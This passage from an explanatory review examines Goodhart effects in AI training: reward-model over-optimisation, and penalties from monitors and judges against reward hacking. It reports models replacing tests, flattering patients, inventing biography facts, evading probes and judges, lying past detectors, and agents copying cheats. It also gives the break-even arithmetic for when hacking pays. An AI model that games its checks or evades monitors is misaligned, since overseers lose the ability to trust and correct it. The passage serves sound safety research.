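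El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender in which the viewer's taste drifts towards whatever the software has already shown. The metric underestimates this drift because it gives the viewer's original taste the weight of 50 past recommendations instead of the correct 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of a setting that controls how fast the software adjusts. Across these values, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. The formula for satisfaction gives up to 100,000 points for a near-perfect match and only about 100 for a miss of 0.1, so extreme scores were built into the simulation. They present the example as suggestive rather than compelling.

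### How often more training makes things worse

Optimisation can work by picking from a list or by training, which changes a policy step by step. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often training on a proxy lowers the true reward in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial worlds in which a computer can calculate the best policy. In some, an agent crosses a grid from corner to corner, sometimes along a cliff edge where it may slip. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states with random transitions between them. For each world, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the true reward. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing how much randomness the training method left in the policy.

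To compare results across worlds, the researchers rescaled each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. They mainly measured how far the true reward fell from its highest value at any level of pressure to its value at full pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases. That percentage doesn't carry over to a real company, because it depends on how the researchers drew the rewards.

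They explain the falls geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction through the solid. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, after which it can only move along that face. The true reward may rise until the policy reaches the face, then fall as the policy moves along it.

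A metric's score can rise without the improvement it stands for even in a feed with only three kinds of clip. In this example, exciting clips score 2 points on the metric, useful ones 1 and filler 0, weighted by their share of the feed. The true benefit to viewers is 1 for exciting clips, 2 for useful ones and 0 for filler.

| Stage of training | Exciting | Useful | Filler | Metric | True benefit |
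|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No filler left | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Full optimisation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The quickest way to raise the metric is to replace filler with exciting clips, which also benefits viewers. Once the filler runs out, the metric can rise only if exciting clips replace useful ones. The drop is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, or 0.1 after rescaling.

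Whether the benefit falls depends on the angle between the two directions, which is 60° here. If viewers instead got a benefit of 2 from exciting clips and 1.5 from useful ones, the angle would be about 16°, and the last stage would raise the benefit from 1.9 to 2.0. More pressure makes a fall more likely because the policy reaches more faces, and each one turns it further from its starting direction.

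Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers are confident that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop training once

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in the policy's frequencies}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which any change could raise the proxy. In the feed, that rate is 1.41, so an angle of 60° sets the limit at 1.22. Replacing filler raises the metric at a rate of 1.41 and replacing useful clips at only 0.71, so training stops when the filler is gone, at the peak of the true benefit.

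With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the worlds with random transitions, the average loss was about 10% but the median was near 0.1%. The rule loses reward because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including those that further training would have increased. A designer who allowed for 60° when viewers actually valued the clips at 2 and 1.5 would have stopped at 1.9 and missed the last 0.1.

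The angle is also hard to estimate, and if the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A good estimate requires some direct evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements. Agreement on past data is weak evidence because the angle depends on every action in every situation, including actions the app has never taken.

### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers face the same problem with reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million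 to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels.

The researchers then optimised a chatbot against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

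where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from their original distribution. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline set in later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

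If the proxy's error were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, so such noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length without limit, and the optimised chatbot rambles. Their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

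Rare answers with undeserved scores can produce the same curve. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. A good answer, with a true quality of 0.9, comes up 49% of the time and has a proxy score of 0.62. A passable one, with a quality of 0.6, also comes up 49% of the time and scores 0.48. The remaining 2% are bad answers that trigger a flaw in the proxy, with a quality of 0.4 and a score of 0.64. Proxy score and quality have a correlation of 0.88. A single random answer has an expected quality of 0.74, and choosing the highest-scoring of four raises it to 0.84. With 19 answers, that improvement is gone. With 100, the highest-scoring answer is usually a bad one, and expected quality falls to 0.47.

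Later researchers have asked how far it is safe to go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among options with normally distributed true values, using comparisons between pairs. If $C$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the designers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

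$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\ K\}}$$

Extra pressure helps until $K$ reaches about $\log C$. Past that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the search, and the designers risk over-optimising. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log C$ but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the peak gold score for each amount of data. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The raters were again simulated, and the law has not yet been tested with human preferences.

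*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which best-of-$n$ and similar methods can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as the rise and fall. Some errors in a proxy have no effect. For example, a proxy that is always exactly five points too high picks the same answers as the true reward.

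### What a second metric changes

If one metric is flawed, an obvious response is to add another. In the simplest case, two surveys each measure $G$ with an error as variable as $G$ itself, and the company selects on their average. If the errors have correlation $c$, the share of the apparent gain that is real becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 + c)/2} = \frac{2}{3 + c}$$

If the errors are independent, the share rises from a half to two-thirds. It stays at a half when $c = 1$, so a second survey of the same people straight after the same clip may add almost nothing.

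Correlated metrics cause a further problem during training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One metric scored how closely the wording of the model's line matched the real one, and the other scored whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the model's output by an average of other measures of text quality and variety instead of human ratings.

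When the researchers trained on either metric alone, the yardstick rose to a turning point, which they called the metric's "proxy point", and then fell. They also fitted a surface to the yardstick as a function of both metrics, and its peak was at a different pair of values from the two proxy points found separately. They attributed the difference to correlation between the metrics. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one task and no training run reached the peak, which was estimated from the fitted surface.

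An invented model shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in enthusiasm $e$, accuracy $a$ and clarity $b$, all starting at zero. One metric measures $e + a$ and the other $e + b$. True quality is $a + b + e - e^2/2$, because a little enthusiasm helps but too much is annoying. Training raises each trait in proportion to its weight in the reward. If the reward is the first metric alone, quality peaks when that metric reaches 4. If the reward is the sum of both metrics, enthusiasm counts twice, so it grows twice as fast as the other traits, and quality peaks when each metric reaches 3. A developer who found the limit of 4 by testing the first metric alone, then used it when training on both, would train too long.

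Moskovitz and colleagues' remedy uses constraints like the survey floor in the video app, but these constraints keep a metric from going too high. It sets the joint proxy points as targets or ceilings, and the algorithm adjusts each metric's weight during training so that no metric goes far past its useful range. This improved the yardstick score, but finding the points requires using the yardstick at least occasionally.

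*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another weakness of fixed weights, found while training language-model agents. The reward gave a point for a correct answer, added points for backing it up with evidence, and subtracted points for cost and repetition. This shaped behaviour better than rewarding correctness alone, but the added components counted whether or not the answer was right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the evidence score has a weight of 0.3, a change that raises the evidence score by 0.5 and lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.1 still raises the average reward by 0.05. Looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, so training shifts towards behaviour that earns the easier points.

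### When moderate pressure helps

Early optimisation improved results in the experiments of both Gao and colleagues and Moskovitz and colleagues. Karwowski and colleagues can guarantee this initial improvement if the angle between proxy and true reward is below 90° and the starting policy tries every action at least sometimes. Under these conditions, the policy starts inside the solid, and a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward.

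It is harder to predict how long optimising a proxy metric will keep improving the true reward, and their initial correlation is a poor guide. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), reward hacking occurred even where proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated. The correlation was lower in trained systems but still high, and it was negative in only one of the four environments tested. On the other hand, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward and proves that, however weak the correlation, there is some environment in which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy. The outcome depends on whether the relationship between proxy and true reward still holds for the behaviour that optimisation eventually favours.

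*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in a metric can even speed up improvement. It analyses policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training chatbots by reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the push towards an answer is the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are excellent and earn a reward of 1, 30% are mediocre and earn 0.5, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards excellent answers is $0.01 \times 0.84$, or about 0.008, while the push towards mediocre answers is $0.30 \times 0.34$, or about 0.1. Training therefore moves the chatbot towards mediocre answers, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A metric that wrongly gave mediocre answers zero would prevent this,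 because only excellent answers would then get a positive push.

They also prove that errors on very unlikely answers barely affect policy gradient, provided that training doesn't go on too long. Best-of-$n$ lacks this protection when $n is high$. In the example with three answers, best-of-100 picks the 2% answer about 87% of the time. A flaw in a metric that does no harm under one optimisation method can therefore do serious harm under another.

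Very capable optimisers are the extreme case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a system that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy for good outcomes leads to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. This is a theorem about an abstract model, and it doesn't show how to find the right amount in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind chatbot training, lists as one of the field's most important open problems the question of when optimising a proxy stays safe.

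Without a general answer, developers can look for the turning point directly. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a simple but expensive method in which developers collect fresh human ratings at intervals during training and stop when the ratings start to fall.

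## What happens when a monitor's verdict is added to the reward

Developers who cannot collect new human ratings for every answer often use a monitor, which is a classifier or language model that scores outputs for bad behaviour, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an answer. Like any other proxy in the reward, the monitor's score can then improve without better behaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating could leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built on this finding in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using 670 training runs to learn when monitors fail in this way and what developers can do about it.

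### Three tasks with a known loophole

Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, in every run. They trained it on three tasks, each with a flaw in its reward.

In the coding task, the model solves medium and hard programming problems. It earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests, but it can replace the tests with its own. In the medical task, it answers patients' questions, which come with a suggested diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so the model can learn to flatter. In the biography task, it writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for accuracy, writing quality and the number of facts. The number of facts counts double, which rewards making them up.

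The training method generates 16 answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wong and colleagues repeated each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data.

The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge is a larger language model that reads the answer and rates it for signs of reward hacking. The standard judge had 235 billion parameters. The judge's instructions did not mention the loophole, and the standard probes were trained on unrelated examples of deception, flattery or invented facts. In the simplest set-up, the penalty for a flagged answer equalled the reward for a correct solution.

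For the coding task, Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

### Why accuracy before training predicted little

Models hacked the reward in all ten coding runs without a monitor, and in most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a judge. After training, models penalised by the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those penalised by the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

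Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, because nothing about an answer makes an error more likely. Real monitors make systematic errors, and training can favour the answers that cause them.

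The models did learn to evade the real monitors. In three of the runs with the standard judge, its accuracy fell by 43% over training. Three other judges, not used in those runs, lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same models' answers. A company that penalises outputs with one judge and checks them with another may therefore have a less independent check than it thinks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a related finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine judges together were worth about two independent votes.

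The survey covers training in which a program or model checks each answer and supplies the reward. It reaches much the same conclusion about the checker's errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong approvals that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse progress, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. After about 50 steps, nearly every answer earned the reward, so progress stalled. They then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed their answers in one direction.

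Improving a checker's performance on a fixed test set may also do little to improve the models trained with it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), extra training raised the share of correct answers that a checker recognised from 49% to 62% and made its approvals more reliable, but models trained with the improved checker did little better than models trained with simple matching rules.

Other measurements made before training can be more informative. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that auditing the direction of a checker's errors, such as whether it tends to approve too much, predicted which of four patterns a training run would follow. The judge's capability also seems to matter. Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges tended to lose less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking, although all the judges had scored similarly before it. *Reward Hacking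 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that with a strong judge, the training score stayed close to the verdicts of a separate panel of models.

### When hacking pays

Part of this can be worked out from the rewards. In the coding task, a hack that escapes the monitor earns 3.5 points, and one that it catches earns 0.5 after the 3-point penalty. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average is

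$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and, around the time hacking usually begins, has about a 35% chance of earning the other 3, for an average reward of 1.55. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average falls by 0.3 to 1.25, which is still more than hacking earns.

More generally, let $R$ be the reward for a correct solution, $P$ the penalty, $s$ the share of problems the model can solve and $p$ the monitor's accuracy, assumed to be the same for hacks and honest attempts. The 0.5 points for compiling cancel out, and honesty pays better when

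$$sR - (1-p)P > R - pP$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-s)R}{2P}$$

With $R = P = 3$ and $s = 0.35$, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. The table gives this accuracy for other penalties and for solve rates of 20% and 49%, which were Qwen3-4B's starting rates on the hardest and easiest sets of coding problems.

| Share of problems solved | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
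|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | 90% | 70% |
| 35% | Impossible | 82.5% | 66% |
| 49% | Impossible | 75.5% | 63% |

With a penalty of 1.5, even a perfect monitor would not deter hacking, because a caught hack would still earn 2 points, more than the average honest attempt. This fits the experiments, in which light penalties did not reduce hacking.

Real monitors make the two kinds of error at different rates. For them, the share of hacks caught minus the share of honest answers wrongly flagged must exceed $(1-s)R/P$, which is 0.65 in the main example. Before training, the standard judge caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest answers, a difference of 0.64, so it was already close to break-even before its accuracy fell. The probe's difference was only 0.41.

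Models trained with GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the standard judge. The starting figures used in the calculation, including GLM 5.1's difference of 0.63, cannot account for this gap. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, which might explain it.

Averages also hide what happens on the hardest problems. If the model cannot solve a problem, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5 points. With a penalty of 3, a perfect monitor reduces the reward for a hack to the same 0.5, and with any less accurate monitor, hacking earns more than an honest attempt.

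A further assumption is that every hack is equally likely to be caught. This matters in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), where a lie detector helped label training data for a chatbot. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies, a lie picked at random earns $2 - 3q$ on average, so training should favour honesty once $q$ exceeds one third.

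In reinforcement learning experiments, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive when the lie detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. This is probably because training selected for lies that the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave also found that models trained with a sensitive enough lie detector were mostly honest. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model reduced lying, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Training on a fixed set of answers, which gives the model little chance to discover what the detector misses, also reduced lying. With realistic detectors, fewer than 25% of the answers from models trained this way were deceptive.

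### Too little signal and too much

According to the table, a developer with a mediocre monitor could simply raise the penalty. Wong and colleagues found that this reduces hacking but can make evasion worse. They measure the monitor's share of the training signal as *monitor reward dominance*:

$$D = \operatorname{avg}_{t_0 \to t_{20}} \left( \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|} \right)$$

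Here $r_{\text{monitor}}$ is the penalty, $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for code that compiles, and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for passing the tests. The average covers the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerges.

Suppose nearly all answers compile in those steps and 20% are correct, so the ordinary reward averages 1.1 points. A monitor that flags 5% of answers, at 3 points each, subtracts 0.15 points on average, so its dominance is about 0.14. A more sensitive monitor that flags 60% subtracts 1.8 points, so its dominance is about 1.6. Since there are hardly any hacks yet, nearly all these penalties are false alarms. With the more sensitive monitor, the model can gain more by lowering the monitor's score than by solving problems, and training pushes it to do that first.

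Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity and the way they applied its verdict. Set-ups with higher dominance had less hacking (correlation −0.65). To measure evasion of probes, they compared a probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. The scores fell more in set-ups with higher dominance, but the relationship was weak (correlation −0.24). Dominance therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in this measure of evasion, so the evidence that a strong signal suppresses hacking is much better than the evidence that it causes evasion. The judge set-ups covered too narrow a range of dominance (0 to 0.15) for a useful test of evasion.

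The most extreme set-up combined a double-weight penalty with one that rose in proportion to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the model degenerated and gave only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless. This can happen because the training method compares answers within a group. If most answers in the group are wrong and penalised, a useless answer that escapes the penalty scores above average, and training reinforces it. Wong and colleagues count these runs as hacked because the model is exploiting the monitor instead of the tests. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of the 670 runs, and two of those cases arose from a different reward that gave partial credit for partly correct code.

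A run can also look successful while the monitor deteriorates. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never hacked, and the share of answers flagged fell from about 60% to almost nothing. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a set of known hacks, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before the run. Someone watching only the answers and the number of alarms would have seen steady improvement and no sign that the probe had become worse at detecting hacks.

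Leaving flagged answers out of training, instead of penalising them, gives the model less information about the monitor. With probes, this prevented the fall in probe scores caused by changes in the model's activations, but some runs still hacked. With judges, it brought no benefit. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful hack, four of ten runs went on to hack. The labels did not cover failed attempts to replace the tests, or replacements that accompanied a correct solution, so replacing the tests could still become more common. Removing the labelled hacks stopped them from being rewarded but, unlike a penalty, did not discourage the behaviour.

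### Easier tasks and better monitors

The break-even accuracy falls as the model solves more problems, so hacking should be less common on easier problems, and it was. Without a monitor, 60% of runs hacked on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the hardest, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set. When Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs for twice as long, the rate of hacking barely changed, which suggests that easier problems reduced hacking rather than just delaying it. Runs with monitors also hacked less often on easier problems.

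They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They used easier problems, made the monitors more sensitive, chose a more capable judge, and used the probes to remove flagged answers instead of penalising them.

In the medical task, the simple probe penalty did not reduce flattery. The improved version reduced it by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. On a test set, the new probe setting caught 75% of flattering answers, up from 18% with the original setting, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the others, up from 10%. The improved judge reduced flattery by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

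The biography results were more uneven. Neither monitor helped as a simple penalty. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. This probe caught 68% of hacks in a test set but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

Even the judge's success depends partly on the definition of hacking, which counted only biographies with many facts and very low accuracy. The average accuracy score was 0.11 without a monitor and 0.32 with the improved judge. It was higher still, at 0.49, when Wong and colleagues instead removed the loophole from the reward by giving the number of facts its normal weight.

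These results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways. Wong and colleagues also knew each loophole in advance, so they could label the hacks, use labelled examples to adjust some of the monitors' thresholds, and measure exactly what a monitor missed. A company watching for harms it has not yet identified can do none of this. Related work also relies on a narrow range of models, as 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

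### When other agents can see a rejected cheat

A monitor's verdict can affect behaviour without training, because AI agents that work together can read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to cheat could pass every test. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In many of the 17 experiments, agents could also see their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

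When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those in teams who saw an accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

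The 34% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from seeing the rejected code. When agents in teams learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. The comparison between labels is firmer evidence, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only whether it was labelled accepted or rejected. Agents copied it much more often when it was accepted, but most still copied it when it was rejected. This may be because even rejected code shows agents a way to pass the faulty test.

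Most of the experiments used a single model, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, the shared record showed one cheater's code without a label, and 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

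## How effort and harm move to what is not measured

Code that exploits a faulty test gets a score it doesn't deserve, but an added metric can lead to harm even when its score is accurate. Suppose the video company wants fewer reports, and its engineers achieve this honestly by finding the clips that upset people and keeping them out of the feed. If those engineers used to work on removing scams, and scams now spread, then moving them to reduce reports has exposed viewers to a harm that nobody was monitoring.

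This is displacement, the movement of effort or harm from measured outcomes to unmeasured ones. It differs from gaming, in which the score improves but the thing it is meant to measure does not, because in displacement both improve while something else gets worse. A more accurate metric would expose gaming, but a more accurate count of reports would not reveal the scams.

### Paying for satisfaction with civility

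Whether displacement leaves people worse off depends on how much they lose for each gain. Suppose a social media feed's reward counts watch time. The company adds a satisfaction score from user surveys to the reward, and one more point on this score is worth 3 to users. The feed can gain the point by showing shorter, more useful posts, which reduces watch time by an amount worth 2 to users. It can also gain the point by showing more posts that mock outsiders. Each user enjoys these posts, but every user is an outsider to somebody, so the posts make the platform less civil for everyone, a loss worth 5.

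Suppose the reward counts satisfaction and watch time at exactly what they are worth to users.

| How the feed gains one point of satisfaction | Change in reward, civility not counted | Change in reward, civility counted | True change for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up watch time | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Gives up civility | +3 | −2 | −2 |

If the reward omits civility, the optimiser reduces it, and users lose 2 when they could have gained 1. The company would have done better not to add the satisfaction score. The score is still accurate, since users are a point more satisfied with their feeds. Watch time hasn't fallen either, so the company's dashboard shows higher satisfaction with no loss of watch time. If the company had set a floor for satisfaction, the multiplier, which measures the reward lost per unit of satisfaction, would be zero.

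Weighting civility at its true value of 5 fixes the problem, though in this example a rough weight would also work. With a weight of $w$, giving up civility changes the reward by $3 - w$, so the optimiser gives up watch time instead once $w$ exceeds 2. If a company uses the correct weight of 5 but has a poor civility classifier, the classifier only has to register more than 40% of the loss. That holds unless the optimiser finds kinds of rudeness that the classifier misses, as models trained against monitors often did.

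The problem also disappears if civility rises with satisfaction. Suppose users dislike mockery, so a ruder feed lowers their satisfaction. The optimiser must then give up watch time to gain the point of satisfaction, and users gain 1 plus the value of any extra civility. If each point of satisfaction brings civility worth 1, they gain 2, even though nobody measures civility.

### The multitask model

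Economists call two activities substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis of how this affects incentives. One of its examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

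In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer receives a benefit $B(t)$ but sees only imperfect measurements, $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed error. The wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus rate $\alpha_i$ for each measurement. The employer chooses the bonus rates that give the two of them the greatest joint surplus:

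$$\max_{\alpha,\,t}\; B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{\top} \Sigma\, \alpha \quad \text{subject to } t \text{ maximising } \alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

The last term of the surplus is the burden that an unpredictable wage places on the worker. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, $r$, and with the size of the measurement errors, whose variances and covariances make up $\Sigma$. The condition means that, given the bonuses, the worker chooses the effort that maximises pay minus the personal cost of that effort.

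Suppose a teacher has two tasks, basic skills ($t_1$) and higher-order thinking ($t_2$), and tests measure only basic skills. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the test's error. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast each task gets more tiring as the teacher does more of it. $C_{12}$ measures how much harder it gets to do more of one task as the teacher does more of the other. It is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

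For a numerical example, let the cost be $\tfrac12(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + k\,t_1 t_2 - 2(t_1 + t_2)$. The last term is the pleasure the teacher takes in teaching, and $C_{12}$ equals $k$. Suppose the test has no error and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1.

| How the tasks interact | $k$ | Best bonus rate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 1.5 |

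When the tasks are substitutes and there is no bonus, the teacher puts 1.33 units of effort into each. With a bonus rate of 0.5, the teacher puts 2 units into basic skills and 1 into thinking, which is the best the employer can do. With a bonus rate of 1, the full value of basic skills, the teacher puts in 2.67 and 0.67, and the joint surplus is no higher than with no bonus. If thinking is worth 3 instead of 1, the formula gives a bonus rate of −0.5, and any positive bonus does net harm even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable. A negative bonus is impractical because a teacher could collect it by letting students do badly, so the best remaining choice is a fixed salary.

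The result is starker when the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and in their model a job done with neither is worthless. A contractor on a fixed fee will willingly work up to some limit and divide the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put all their effort into punctuality. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

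Holmstrom and Milgrom give fast-food restaurants as an example that fits the model. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, perhaps because a bonus would lead them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Under the model, instead of weakening incentives, an employer can also measure the neglected task, restrict the activities that compete with it, or split the job so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest.

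Parts of this analysis apply to software. A video app has limited places in its feed, just as a teacher has limited hours, so rewarding one kind of clip leaves fewer places for others. But a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches some thinking skills because she enjoys the work, whereas a ranking algorithm has no tendency to preserve anything its reward ignores. The nearest equivalent to a fixed salary is weak optimisation pressure, which keeps the policy close to one that people already found acceptable. The analysis applies more directly to the company's staff, since engineers whose promotions depend on watch time have an incentive to neglect work that nobody measures.

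### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers routinely cannot make the reward complete, though that would be an obvious remedy. It compares the reasons to those for gaps in contracts. People who draft contracts leave out some terms because they would be too expensive to enforce, and engineers leave out some goals because they cannot turn them into a usable reward. Drafters also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting a judge with better information to fill them later.

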